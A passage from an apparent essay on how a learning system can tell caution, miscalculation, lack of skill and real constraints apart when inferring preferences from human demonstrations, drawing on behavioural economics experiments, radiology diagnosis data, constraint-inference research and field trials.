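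One of these results resembles the lorry driver's choice. Participants treated a 10% chance of losing 25 dollars as worse than its average loss of 2.50 dollars, and they also treated its mirror, a certain loss of 2.50 dollars, as worse than it was.

Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference comes from the difficulty of combining several amounts into one value. Making the arithmetic easier changed little, so he thinks people use rules of thumb to avoid setting up the problem. The patterns were weaker among students who could earn five times as much. For these students, the mirrors produced 82% of the misvaluation of chances and 54% of the loss aversion found in the lotteries. If he is right, a learner that copies people's caution will often be copying their failure to work out what an option is worth.

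### Did people understand the mirrors?

In 2025 Uri Simonsohn summarised, on the blog Data Colada, a critique of Oprea's study that he had written with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. They found that 75% of Oprea's participants had answered at least one of the comprehension questions about the payments incorrectly. In the remaining 25%, the median participant priced most mirrors correctly and still showed the usual patterns in the lotteries. Another sign of confusion was that about 21% of participants gave incoherent prices, such as more for a 10% chance of 25 dollars than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

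Confusion could produce Oprea's results in two ways. People who mistake a mirror for a lottery will price it like one. People who answer at random will tend to name prices near the middle of the scale, which are too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. This is the layout effect that Andersson and colleagues found, and it imitates the usual pattern for both lotteries and mirrors. Wu therefore ran an experiment with choices between two options, where random answers pull the results towards an even split and cannot create the pattern. His participants treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently.

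In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) attributes the change in results to the use of medians. Even among people who answered every question correctly, the mean price of the mirrors was wrong in the expected direction in every task, and about three-quarters of the errors were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was also about as strong in this group. He adds that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, with feedback after each wrong answer, and that the error rate fell by more than half from the first question to the last. In his view, wrong answers mostly show that people weren't trying hard. People who gave more wrong answers showed stronger patterns in lotteries as well as mirrors, which wouldn't happen if they were only mistaking mirrors for lotteries.

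Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, defends the medians. Most of the median mirror prices stayed exactly the same when he repeatedly resampled the participants, and far more people gave prices near the median than near the mean. He thinks the share of people who show a pattern is more informative than either the median or the mean.

Both descriptions fit the data. Most people who answered the questions correctly also priced the mirrors correctly, and those who didn't usually erred in the direction Oprea predicts. The dispute over averages matters less for a learner than for economists, because a learner could infer more about a driver from her own prices for mirrors than from a crowd's mean or median.

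Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that such errors can occur without risk, but objects to what Oprea infers from them. The patterns are those of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people respond to gambles. Wakker points out that they based the theory on general principles of perception, such as how people notice changes in brightness or temperature, and considered some of its consequences irrational. Finding the patterns in riskless tasks therefore supports the theory, and a feature shared by risky and riskless choices can still be a real feature of both.

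Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea reserves it for a ranking that should count when judging someone's welfare, whereas economists often use it for whatever a person chooses. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says his article does not reject prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour.

As with the insurance choices, whether a distortion is a taste or an error matters when a learner has to make its own choices instead of predicting the driver's. If she mistakenly treats a 2% risk as 8%, the learner should correct for that. Wakker cites a method he published with Bleichrodt and Pinto in 2001 that removes such distortions from people's choices and keeps the rest. Here, the learner would restore the risk to 2%, weigh minutes lost and gained equally, as she does, and value the shortcut at +10.

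### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues then compared three ways of detecting mistakes, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The main experiment had 999 participants, who made 20 choices each. In a typical risky task, they chose between a sure amount and a bag of tickets that paid 30 dollars with a known probability and nothing otherwise. The sure amount was one dollar above the bag's average payout as often as it was one dollar below, so someone who compared only averages would take the sure amount half the time. In riskless copies of these tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula.

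To check understanding, the researchers asked participants to fill in, for each option, the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and the payment it brought. To measure confidence, they asked for a rating from 0 to 100 after each choice. The remaining test, Oprea's, checks for the same pattern in the riskless copies. The table shows what each test implies about the choices between a sure amount and a gamble.

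| Test | Sign of a mistake | How often people chose the safe option | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | errors in the table of chances and payments | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | caution is not a mistake |
| Confidence | a rating below 50 | 43% at low confidence, 78% otherwise | a lack of caution is a mistake |
| Riskless copies | the same pattern without risk | 76% in risky tasks, 64% in riskless copies | caution is a mistake |

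The test results conflicted in the same way for another habit, the common ratio effect. When the researchers cut the chances of both options to a fifth of their original values, people chose the safer one about 15 percentage points less often, although under standard theory the change should make no difference.

Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three tests, though each could in principle be detecting a different kind of error. In the riskless tasks, where one answer is objectively right, the check on understanding missed about a quarter of the wrong choices because the participants who made them had filled in the table correctly.

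People often report low confidence in a risky choice because it might turn out badly, rather than because they doubt the decision. The researchers asked 600 new participants why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, were top reasons for 22% of risky choices and 52% of riskless ones. A driver who rates her confidence in the shortcut at 40 may only mean that she could get stuck.

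Some participants mistook the riskless copies for risky tasks, as Oprea's critics suspected. When participants filled in the tables before choosing, 12% of the tables for riskless tasks showed that the person thought the payment was uncertain. In those tasks people chose the safe-looking option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the rest.

As in Oprea's study, another experiment used the same pictures for both kinds of task, and three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Those who made none chose the safe-looking option 49% of the time in the riskless tasks, as correct calculation would produce, but chose the safe option 81% of the time in the risky ones. This is hard to reconcile with Oprea's view that wrong answers mainly reflect low effort, because if they did, careful people should have been less cautious in both kinds of task. In the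 main experiment, errors on the comprehension questions also predicted later confusion about riskless tasks, despite corrective feedback.

Some people avoided a riskless option because they didn't trust their own arithmetic and so couldn't be sure how much it paid. When option B paid more, participants chose it 93% of the time if only option A required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only B did.

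Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the riskless copies give no good reason to call caution a mistake. Some cautious choices may still be mistakes, because the check on understanding misses errors even in easy tasks. The risky tasks in their study also involved only gains, while the lorry driver faces a small chance of a large loss. Oprea's tasks included losses, so they are closer to her situation, but many participants misunderstood them.

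### Comparing choices with outcomes

Researchers can also look for misjudgement in ordinary records if those records include outcomes. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could explain an expert's decisions. He applies the test to bail judges, who must predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released.

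A judge who predicts accurately releases defendants below some level of risk and detains those above it. She can set that level anywhere, depending on how she weighs the harm of detention against the harm of a missed court date, but the defendants she releases should not be riskier on average than those she detains. If the people she releases from one group miss court more often than the people she detains from another group would have, no single level explains her decisions, so she must be misjudging somebody's risk.

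This reasoning needs an excluded variable, here a recorded characteristic that helps to predict missed court dates but does not affect how the judge weighs them. Without one, her decisions might reflect a preference for being stricter with some groups than with others. Rambachan also needs information about how detained defendants would have behaved. New York City assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so he can use the defendants whom lenient judges release to bound the risk posed by those whom stricter judges detain. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes.

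The weather could play the same role on the mountain road. Suppose the driver takes the shortcut on frosty days, when she gets stuck on 3% of trips, but avoids it on windy days, when colleagues with the same skill and lorries get stuck on only 0.5%. If the saving and the delay are the same in all weathers, she is accepting a larger risk and refusing a smaller one for the same benefit. Neither caution nor a toll can explain that, so she probably overestimates the danger of wind or underestimates the danger of frost. This conclusion doesn't follow if she hates driving in a crosswind, or if a rule closes the pass to lorries in high winds, because the weather would then affect more than the risk.

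The comparison can't be made from a log with no crossings. A driver who never takes the shortcut may have accurate beliefs and accept almost no risk.

### A riskless copy of the mountain road

For such a driver, the haulier could build something like Oprea's mirrors in a simulator. He tells her that both roads are open and free, and pays her for every minute she saves. Before each trip, a screen shows 100 cards for the shortcut. On 98 of them the shortcut saves 20 minutes, and on the other two it loses 480. In the risky version, the computer draws one card if she takes the shortcut. In the riskless version, it applies the average of all the cards, so the shortcut always saves 10 minutes. The computer also does the driving, so her own mistakes at the wheel cannot add risk.

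In the riskless version, she loses 10 minutes' pay whenever she stays on the main road, however cautious she is. If σ is 5 minutes, a driver who works out the average takes the shortcut on 88% of trips and one who counts the risk as 40 minutes takes it on about 2%, so twenty trips are enough to tell them apart.

The dispute over mirrors suggests some precautions. Before each trip, the haulier should ask the driver how the shortcut could affect her travel time, because she may have mistaken the riskless version for the risky one. On some trips, the shortcut should be worse than the main road, so that random choices don't always look like the same error. On others, the cards should describe the main road while the screen gives a single figure for the shortcut. If she then avoids the main road, she may be avoiding whichever road requires a calculation.

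The table shows what to expect from drivers who each have one reason for avoiding the real road.

| Reason for avoiding the real road | Risky version | Riskless version | What she expects from the shortcut in the riskless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, and she understands the rules | main road | shortcut | it saves 10 minutes |
| Caution, and she mistakes the riskless version for the risky one | main road | main road | it may save 20 minutes or lose 480 |
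| She combines the figures wrongly | main road | main road | it loses time every trip |
| She doubts her own arithmetic | main road | main road | it probably saves 10 minutes |
| False belief about the odds, lack of skill, a toll or a ban | shortcut | shortcut | it saves 10 minutes |

The last row shows what the simulator misses. The simulator tests only how a driver acts on the correct odds shown on the screen, so a woman who wrongly thinks that one lorry in ten gets stuck on the real pass will still behave sensibly in the simulator. To find that kind of misjudgement, the haulier has to ask her for her odds and compare them with the breakdown records.

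Even if the driver gets the riskless version wrong, she may have another reason to avoid the real road. Oprea classified 22% of his participants as showing the usual patterns in the mirrors and more strongly in the lotteries, so a driver may both miscalculate and dislike risk. To check, the haulier can show the average saving on the screen in the risky version. If she starts taking the shortcut, her miscalculation was probably enough to keep her away, but Bernheim and colleagues warn that people may also respond to such a figure because they think the experimenter wants them to. The haulier could therefore also show the average on some trips where it favours the main road. A driver who has corrected her arithmetic will take whichever road the figure favours, but one who thinks the haulier wants her on the mountain may take the shortcut regardless.

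The design could also work for a robot arm. Suppose an operator always moves the arm slowly past a row of glasses, although a fast pass would break a glass only once in 50 times and the time it saves is worth more than a fiftieth of a glass. In the riskless version, the software charges a fiftieth of a glass for each fast pass and never breaks anything. An operator who speeds up was probably avoiding the risk of breaking a glass. One who understands the charge and still moves slowly may be misjudging what a fiftieth of a glass is worth or acting out of habit, and the riskless version cannot show which.

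## Avoidance from lack of skill

The computer did the driving in the simulator, so the test could not show how well the driver would handle the real hairpins. If she handles them badly, she is right to stay on the main road. To separate lack of skill from caution, we can define skill as the set of outcomes a person can achieve, and preference as her choice among them. Any driver can lower her chance of getting stuck by taking the hairpins more slowly. A skilled driver gets stuck less often at the same speed, but her choice of speed is still a preference.

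Part of the skill is judgement. A driver may handle the hairpins well but be unable to tell in the morning whether the pass will be icy, so she sets out on the wrong days and gets stuck more often than her colleagues. This kind of skill is easier to analyse, because signal detection theory has dealt with it since the 1950s.

### Skill as a curve, preference as a point

Suppose the pass is icy on 10% of mornings, and lorries always get stuck on icy mornings and never on clear ones. A driver who can't tell the difference has a 10% chance of getting stuck each time she sets out. On average, the shortcut would lose her 30 minutes, so she never takes it.

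A driver with some ability to judge the weather forms an impression x of how bad the pass looks. In the standard model, x follows a bell curve centred on 0 on clear mornings and on d′ on icy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The larger d′ is, the better she can tell the mornings apart. She stays on the main road whenever x is above a threshold that she chooses. If F is the share of clear mornings on which she stays away, and H the share of icy ones, then

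H = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(F)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotting H against F gives one curve for each value of d′, called a receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. Her skill fixes the curve, and her threshold picks a point on it.

She loses 20 minutes if she stays away on a clear morning and 480 if she crosses on an icy one. To lose the least time on average, she should stay away when her impression is more than (0.9 × 20)/(0.1 × 480) = 0.375 times as likely on an icy morning as on a clear one. The table compares two drivers who follow this rule with a much more cautious one.

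| Driver | d′ | Stays away on clear mornings | Stays away on icy mornings | Stays away overall | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, goes by averages | 2.5 | 20% | 95% | 27% | once in 200 mornings |
| Poor judge, goes by averages | 0.8 | 80% | 95% | 81% | once in 190 mornings |
| Good judge, very cautious | 2.5 | 79% | over 99.9% | 81% | once in 21,000 mornings |

The poor judge avoids the pass three times as often as the good judge who shares her aims. The cautious driver avoids it just as often as the poor judge, but for that she must dislike getting stuck as much as losing three weeks. A learner that has data only on how often each driver avoids the pass can't tell the cautious driver from the poor judge. It could if it also had data on the outcomes of their crossings, because the poor judge gets stuck on nearly 3% of hers and the cautious driver on about 0.025%.

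Medical researchers use the same model. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* applied it to six examiners who looked for malignancy in a salivary gland. Their d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two with the lowest values were also the most willing to call a case malignant. They may have been more worried about missing a cancer, but poor discrimination could have the same effect. The usual measure of where someone sets the threshold, the threshold minus d′/2, is −0.4 for the driver who judges well and goes by averages and −1.2 for the poor judge, even though both weigh the two errors identically. Six examiners are too few to decide between the explanations, especially since the interval around the lowest d′ runs from 0.39 to 1.34.

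### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separated skill from preference on a far larger scale, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients arrive unpredictably and radiologists' availability varies, so X-rays at a given place and time are assigned to radiologists almost at random.

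Each radiologist decides whether to diagnose pneumonia and start antibiotics. Her diagnosis rate is the share of her patients she diagnoses with pneumonia, and her miss rate is the share who leave without a diagnosis and return with pneumonia within ten days. Like staying on the main road, diagnosing is the safe choice and hides what would otherwise have happened, because after antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

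Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. Diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th, and miss rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even at the same diagnosis rate, the 10th and 90th percentiles of miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points.

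Random assignment of patients makes it possible to rank some radiologists by skill without any further model. Let S be the share of patients who have pneumonia, which random assignment makes the same for every radiologist. A radiologist with diagnosis rate P and miss rate M correctly diagnoses S − M of her patients and wrongly diagnoses P − (S − M). Suppose one radiologist diagnoses 9% and misses 0.5%, while a colleague diagnoses 12% and misses 1.5%. Per 100 patients, the colleague finds one fewer real case and makes four more false diagnoses. S cancels out of both differences, so its value isn't needed. No preference between the two kinds of error would lead a doctor to make more of both, so the colleague must be less skilled.

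If the colleague had diagnosed 12% and missed only 0.2%, she would have found more real cases but also raised more false alarms. She might be more cautious, more skilled, or both, so diagnosis and miss rates alone can rank only some pairs of diagnosticians by skill.

To rank the rest, the researchers assumed that each radiologist forms a signal of how likely the patient is to be ill and diagnoses everyone above a threshold that suits her preferences. The signal's correlation with the patient's true condition averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with a range of 5.60 to 7.91. Because a miss counts so heavily, a radiologist with a noisy signal does best to diagnose more people, just as the poor judge of the weather does best to avoid the pass.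 Even so, she misses more cases than a radiologist with a more accurate signal.

According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a plain-language summary of the research, giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences would reduce variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates. These figures come from separate simulations and don't add up to 100%.

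Much of the earlier research assumed that decision-makers differ only in their preferences. A hospital acting on that assumption might set one diagnostic threshold for all its radiologists, but in the simulations a single threshold led to more missed cases and worse outcomes overall. Raising the skill of the weakest quarter to the 25th percentile worked much better. Similarly, if a machine trained on the radiologists' decisions reads X-rays more accurately than they do, it could use their weighting of errors, which treats a miss as nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, but it shouldn't copy how often they diagnose.

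"Skill" in this model includes more than talent. The more skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, so some of the difference in skill may be effort. Some may also come from consulting other clinicians, which radiologists often do. If a learner estimated a demonstrator's skill in this sense, a low estimate could reflect either inability or lack of effort.

### Applying the model to demonstrations

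Demonstrators are rarely assigned tasks at random. A haulier may give the hardest routes to the best drivers, who then get stuck more often than novices on easy ones. Microeconomic Insights describes the same problem for the radiologists. One who saw sicker patients would have both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate even if she were as skilled as her colleagues. Chan and colleagues checked for this and found that patient characteristics strongly related to missed pneumonia hardly predicted which radiologist a patient got. Their main results also held in a group of hospitals where patient characteristics were especially well balanced across radiologists. Someone who collects demonstrations on a robot arm can have software assign the tasks at random.

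A second difficulty is that a driver's decisions affect the situations she faces later in the journey, whereas a radiologist's decision about one X-ray doesn't affect the next patient. A driver who enters a hairpin too fast makes the following bend harder for herself, so she ends up in situations her colleagues never face, and the learner can't compare her with them there.

Rare failures also take many recordings to detect. If an operator breaks a glass on 1% of fast passes, there is a 61% chance that she breaks none in 50 recorded passes. A radiologist reads enough X-rays for a 1% miss rate to show up, but a typical demonstrator may provide only a few dozen recordings.

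Estimating preferences requires a stronger assumption, that people know how skilled they are. Suppose the poor judge of the weather thinks she is a good one and uses the good judge's threshold. She then crosses on more than half of icy mornings. An analyst who knows that her true d′ is 0.8, and assumes she knows it too, will infer that crossing on an icy morning bothers her only as much as losing 125 minutes, when it bothers her as much as losing 480. The analyst would mistake her overconfidence for boldness, just as a driver who underrated herself would seem cautious. People's errors in evaluating their own skill therefore end up in the estimate of their preferences unless the collector asks them how well they expect to do.

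The model also doesn't account for rules. If the firm tells some of its drivers to stay off the pass whenever snow is forecast, they will avoid it on many clear mornings and seldom get stuck, and the model will classify them as cautious.

None of this works when every demonstrator avoids an action, because there are no outcomes from which to measure anyone's skill at it. A driver who stays off the road every morning has F = 1 and H = 1. Every ROC curve passes through that point, so it can't distinguish a superb judge from a hopeless one. Driving skill is harder still to measure, because even an accurate weather forecast contains no information about how well somebody steers.

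Evidence from similar actions can help a little. If the driver has crossed other passes and got stuck on 10% of those trips, it becomes more plausible that she avoids this one because she lacks the skill. But the learner has to assume that the hairpins on all the passes are equally difficult, and she may have chosen the others because they were easier.

### When braking distance looks like a rule

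Lack of skill can distort the inferred constraint even when a real rule causes the avoidance. For example, a driver who needed two hours to cross a pass that closed at 5 pm never started after 3 pm, so an observer could wrongly infer that the pass closed to new traffic at 3.

Qadri and colleagues call the forbidden situations the failure set. They use *backward reachable tube*, a term from control theory, for the larger set of situations from which the system cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind are as bad as they can be.

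Suppose a lorry is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can only brake. At speed v and deceleration b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 5 m/s². If it is any closer at full speed, it will hit the wall, so those positions belong to the tube although only the wall is forbidden. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, she covers another 30 metres before braking, so she has to see the wall from at least 70 metres away. A lorry with better brakes, at 8 m/s², needs only 25 metres to stop before the same wall. If a driverless lorry with the better brakes reacted almost at once, but learned from this driver that anything under 70 metres is forbidden, it would avoid about 45 metres of road that it could safely use.

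Demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set (for example, states where a car has hit a wall) from the tube, which also includes states where failure has become unavoidable (the car is too close to the wall to brake in time). Qadri and colleagues prove in a lemma that the best policy for a person who maximizes reward without ever entering the failure set is the same as for one who does so without ever entering the tube. Anyone who enters the tube must eventually fail, so a person who never fails never enters it. The tube contains the failure set, so a person who avoids the tube also avoids failure.

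Their theorem describes what an idealised learner recovers. It works as follows:

1. Start with no constraint, and find the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. Because of the entropy term, this policy visits every situation with some positive frequency.
2. Train a classifier to tell the situations this policy visits from those the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives each situation the score log(ρ_L/ρ_E), where ρ_L and ρ_E are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit it.
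3. Mark every situation with an infinite score as forbidden.

The expert never enters the tube, so ρ_E is zero and the score is infinite there. Everywhere else ρ_E is positive and the score is finite, so the marked set is exactly the tube.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the reward, solves each step perfectly and can represent any function of the situation. It also assumes that the expert visits every situation outside the tube at least occasionally, which the researchers admit is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of many tasks make this more realistic because together they cover more situations. In the situations they miss, ρ_E is zero for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an unknown toll, and the classifier marks those situations too.

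The experiments used a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction sharply, while the other had less than half as much control. The researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, then collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with different starts and goals. Separately, they computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. The inferred constraints resembled these tubes, with errors where demonstrations were sparse, and the less agile car had the larger one. All the demonstrators were programs, so the experiments did not involve human limits.

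Earlier studies of constraint inference often used agile systems. If a vehicle can stop or turn almost instantly, its tube (the set of states from which it can't avoid the obstacle) is hardly larger than the obstacle, so the method appears to find the obstacle itself. Good results in those tests therefore don't show that the method could tell a rule apart from a heavy lorry's limited ability to stop or turn.

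A constraint learned from a slow vehicle makes an agile one too cautious, but one learned from an extremely agile vehicle is close to the true failure set, and a slower vehicle can use it safely as long as it plans with its own dynamics. Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the situations that every constraint marks as unsafe. For the two lorries above, with no reaction delay, this would reduce the forbidden distance at 20 m/s from 40 metres to 25, so the constraint would still begin well before the wall.

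Slower approaches to the wall could show its position more precisely. At 1 m/s, a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 10 centimetres, so a driver who parks beside the wall shows nearly where it is. This works only if the learner records speed as well as position and some driver has a reason to park there. The mountain pass has no equivalent, because a driver can't take a hairpin partway.

### From a machine's limits to a person's

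Qadri and colleagues' result concerns a vehicle's dynamics, and extending it to a driver's skill is an inference. Reaction time is easy to include, because a delay of 1.5 seconds can go into the equations like any other property of the system. Skill on the hairpins fits less well. A driver who gets stuck 10% of the time usually gets through after taking the turning, so the road beyond it isn't in the tube if the tube means the states from which failure is inevitable. The region she avoids therefore depends on both her skill and the chance of failure she accepts, which is like the tolerated probabilities that McPherson and colleagues estimate.

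Even in the braking example, people leave a margin. Suppose the driver always starts to slow down 90 metres from the wall. The brakes account for 40 of those metres and her reactions for 30. The other 20 may be due to caution or a poor sense of distance. The haulier can test the brakes in a garage and her reactions in an office, so he can subtract both without any crossing or collision, but he has no such test for the last 20 metres.

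Some researchers want to find the inability rather than remove it. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) proposes using constraint inference on people with back pain that has no obvious cause. The algorithm would compare a patient's movements with those that minimise effort and look for positions the patient seems to avoid, which might point to a problem in a particular joint. The inferred "constraint" would be a limit of the patient's body rather than a rule.

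Stocking and colleagues have so far tested the method on simulated pendulums. In one test, the algorithm had to pick the forbidden region from 100 combinations of angle and speed. They recommend that candidate regions be the same size, because a larger one can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's inefficient behaviour. Lack of skill makes this problem worse, because a clumsy person takes many detours from the best path and a big enough forbidden region will account for most of them. An algorithm that allows regions of any size could therefore infer a large forbidden region when the demonstrator was only clumsy.

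### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

If demonstrators differ in skill and do perform the action, a learner can try to work out who is good at what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without rewards or rankings. The learner only needs to know who produced each recording. Every demonstrator i has an expertise ρ between 0 and 1 in each situation s, and chooses action a with probability

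π_i(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n,

where π* is the best policy and n is the number of actions. An expert follows π* exactly, and a complete novice picks at random. The method finds the best policy and everyone's expertise together, by maximising the likelihood of the recordings. For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, lower expertise means more scatter around the expert's movement.

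The method calculates a person's expertise in a situation from two lists of numbers, one for the skills the situation requires and one for the skills the person has. It multiplies the lists item by item, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Someone who is good at one task that needs a steady hand should therefore be good at others that need one.

This structure helps separate a demonstrator's expertise from her best policy. If a driver takes one of two roads on 75% of trips, she may be an expert whose best policy is to mix them in that proportion, or she may have an expertise of 0.5 and a best policy of always taking that road. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the best policy if it knows which skills each situation needs and the situations overlap enough in those skills. With that overlap, a wrong guess about expertise in one situation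 would produce wrong predictions in others. They also assume that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every situation.

The method often improves on ordinary imitation. In one test, a robot arm learned to place a square nut on a rod from demonstrations by six human operators of varying quality. Averaged across different mixtures of their data, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest alternative. The advantage was larger with data from only the two worst operators (46.7% against 39.3%), and it disappeared when the learner had everyone's data. In another test, the learner received chess endgames from five groups of players but not the players' ratings, and its estimates of expertise put the groups in the right order.

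In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators were each expert in one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others. The learned policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44, because the policy learned each task from the demonstrator who was expert in it. When all three demonstrators were expert at everything, the learned policy did slightly worse than they did.

But the model treats lack of skill as noise, and a lorry driver who avoids a road because she can't manage it behaves consistently. Suppose nine drivers at a depot lack the skill for the shortcut's hairpins and take the main road every day, while a tenth, who is trained, takes the shortcut every day. If the main road is the best policy, the model fits the nine perfectly with an expertise of 1 and must treat the trained driver as a novice choosing at random. If the shortcut is the best policy, it must treat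 the nine as the novices. Over 100 trips each, the recorded choices are 2⁸⁰⁰ times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. The learner would therefore conclude that the nine untrained drivers are experts and that the trained driver is choosing at random.

The error comes from assuming that one policy is best for everybody, and more data would strengthen it. The main road is best for the nine, but the shortcut is best for the tenth. Beliaev and colleagues say their model of poor performance is simple and they plan to consider kinds of poor performance other than noisy actions.

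Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had already modelled one consistent kind of error. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given her beliefs about the dynamics, which may be wrong. The learner estimates these beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses them to interpret her actions when the goal is unknown. If someone flying a simulated spacecraft fires the engine too late because she expects it to respond faster than it does, the learner can still infer that she was trying to land. They tested the approach in simulations and with 12 participants.

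This would suit the driver who avoids the shortcut because she thinks she would get stuck, but she may be right. To tell lack of skill from misjudgement, the learner also needs to know how well she actually drives.

That evidence could come from a simulator in which she does the steering herself, if it reproduces the hairpins well. Fifty crossings without getting stuck are 117 times as likely for a driver with a 1% chance of getting stuck on each crossing as for one with a 10% chance. However, she may learn how to drive the hairpins during those fifty crossings.

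## Removing the reasons one at a time and estimating them together

A driver who handles hairpins badly in a simulator may avoid the mountain road for another reason, such as believing that it is closed. To find out why she avoids it, a researcher can remove one possible reason at a time and see whether her behaviour changes. Economists have used this method to study farmers who bought no fertiliser and people who avoided a tournament.

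### Cash and rainfall insurance in Ghana

The median maize farmer in northern Ghana used no farm chemicals, although trials on local plots suggested that spending 60 dollars more per acre on fertiliser added 215 dollars to the harvest. When researchers asked why, farmers most often said they lacked money. They also said they spent less on their farms because they couldn't rely on the rain.

Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, tested both reasons with 502 households. They randomly assigned 117 to receive cash, 135 free rainfall insurance, 95 both and 155 neither. The cash grants averaged $420. The insurance paid out if a rain gauge recorded too many dry or too many wet days in a month.

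Payouts depended only on rainfall, so a farmer's skill couldn't affect them. The insurance therefore reduced the risk from the weather without compensating anyone for crops lost to poor farming.

A shortage of money and a fear of drought lead to opposite predictions about how insurance affects risky investments such as fertiliser. Farmers who fear drought should invest more once they are insured. Farmers who are short of money should invest less, because the promise of a payout after a bad season reduces their need to provide for the future, and they would rather spend what little they have now. The table shows the predictions.

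| What holds farmers back | Cash only | Insurance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | no change | no change | no change |
| Limited credit | more investment | less investment | more investment |
| Uninsured risk | little or no change | more investment | more investment |
| Both problems | more investment | less investment | more investment |

Farmers who had received nothing spent an average of 2,058 dollars in total on their farms. Insurance raised total spending by 266 dollars, cash alone by 2 dollars, and cash and insurance together by 338 dollars. These estimates combine the first year with a second year, when the researchers gave cash to new households and sold insurance at randomly assigned prices.

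The 95% interval for the cash estimate runs from about −290 to +290 dollars, so the study could have missed a substantial effect, and cash did raise spending on chemicals by 56 dollars. The increase in spending from insurance is better evidence against a credit limit. As Karlan and colleagues point out, insured farmers received nothing up front and still found the money to invest.

Some payouts arrived during the growing season and could have paid for part of the extra spending. But insured farmers also cultivated about one more acre, a decision they had to make before any payout. They moved land into maize, which needs rain, and earned less from fruit trees, mostly drought-resistant mangoes. Both changes suggest that they were willing to take more risk with the weather once they were insured.

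The experiment explains what held back investment, but it doesn't show that investing so little was a mistake, because the extra harvest was not clearly worth more than the extra costs. Some households may also have been short of cash while others feared drought, and the results are averages across farmers, so they can't show which households faced which problem.

Insurance is a good test only if people believe it will pay out. Farmers were more likely to buy it after they or people they knew had received a payout, and less likely after a good season in which they had been insured and received no payout. A farmer who doesn't trust the insurer will ignore the offer, and so will one who has never worried about rain.

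### What remained of the taste for competition

In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, Niederle and Vesterlund (2007) removed one explanation after another for the gender gap in choosing to compete, then interpreted what was left. Forty men and 40 women added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. In the first round, they earned 50 cents per correct answer. In the second, they competed in four-person tournaments in which only the best performer earned anything, at two dollars per correct answer. They then chose one of these schemes for a third round, and 73% of the men but only 35% of the women chose the tournament.

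Ability could not explain the gap, because men and women had performed about equally well. Confidence explained some of it, since 75% of the men and 43% of the women thought they had come first in their group. To account for participants' dislike of risk and of learning their rank, the researchers also let them enter their first-round results in a tournament. That choice involved a similar gamble and the same feedback, but no further competing.

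Among men and women with the same performance, the gap was 38 percentage points. It fell to 28 after Niederle and Vesterlund controlled for confidence, and to 16 after they also controlled for the choice about past results. They attributed the remaining 16 points, or 43% of the gap, to a difference in how much men and women like to compete.

They had not measured that taste directly, so the conclusion depends on how well they had measured everything else. Suppose the whole gap comes from confidence, and a share m of the variation in people's answers about confidence, within each sex, reflects real differences. The rest is noise. A linear regression that controls for the answers then leaves

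unexplained gap = (1 − m) × original gap.

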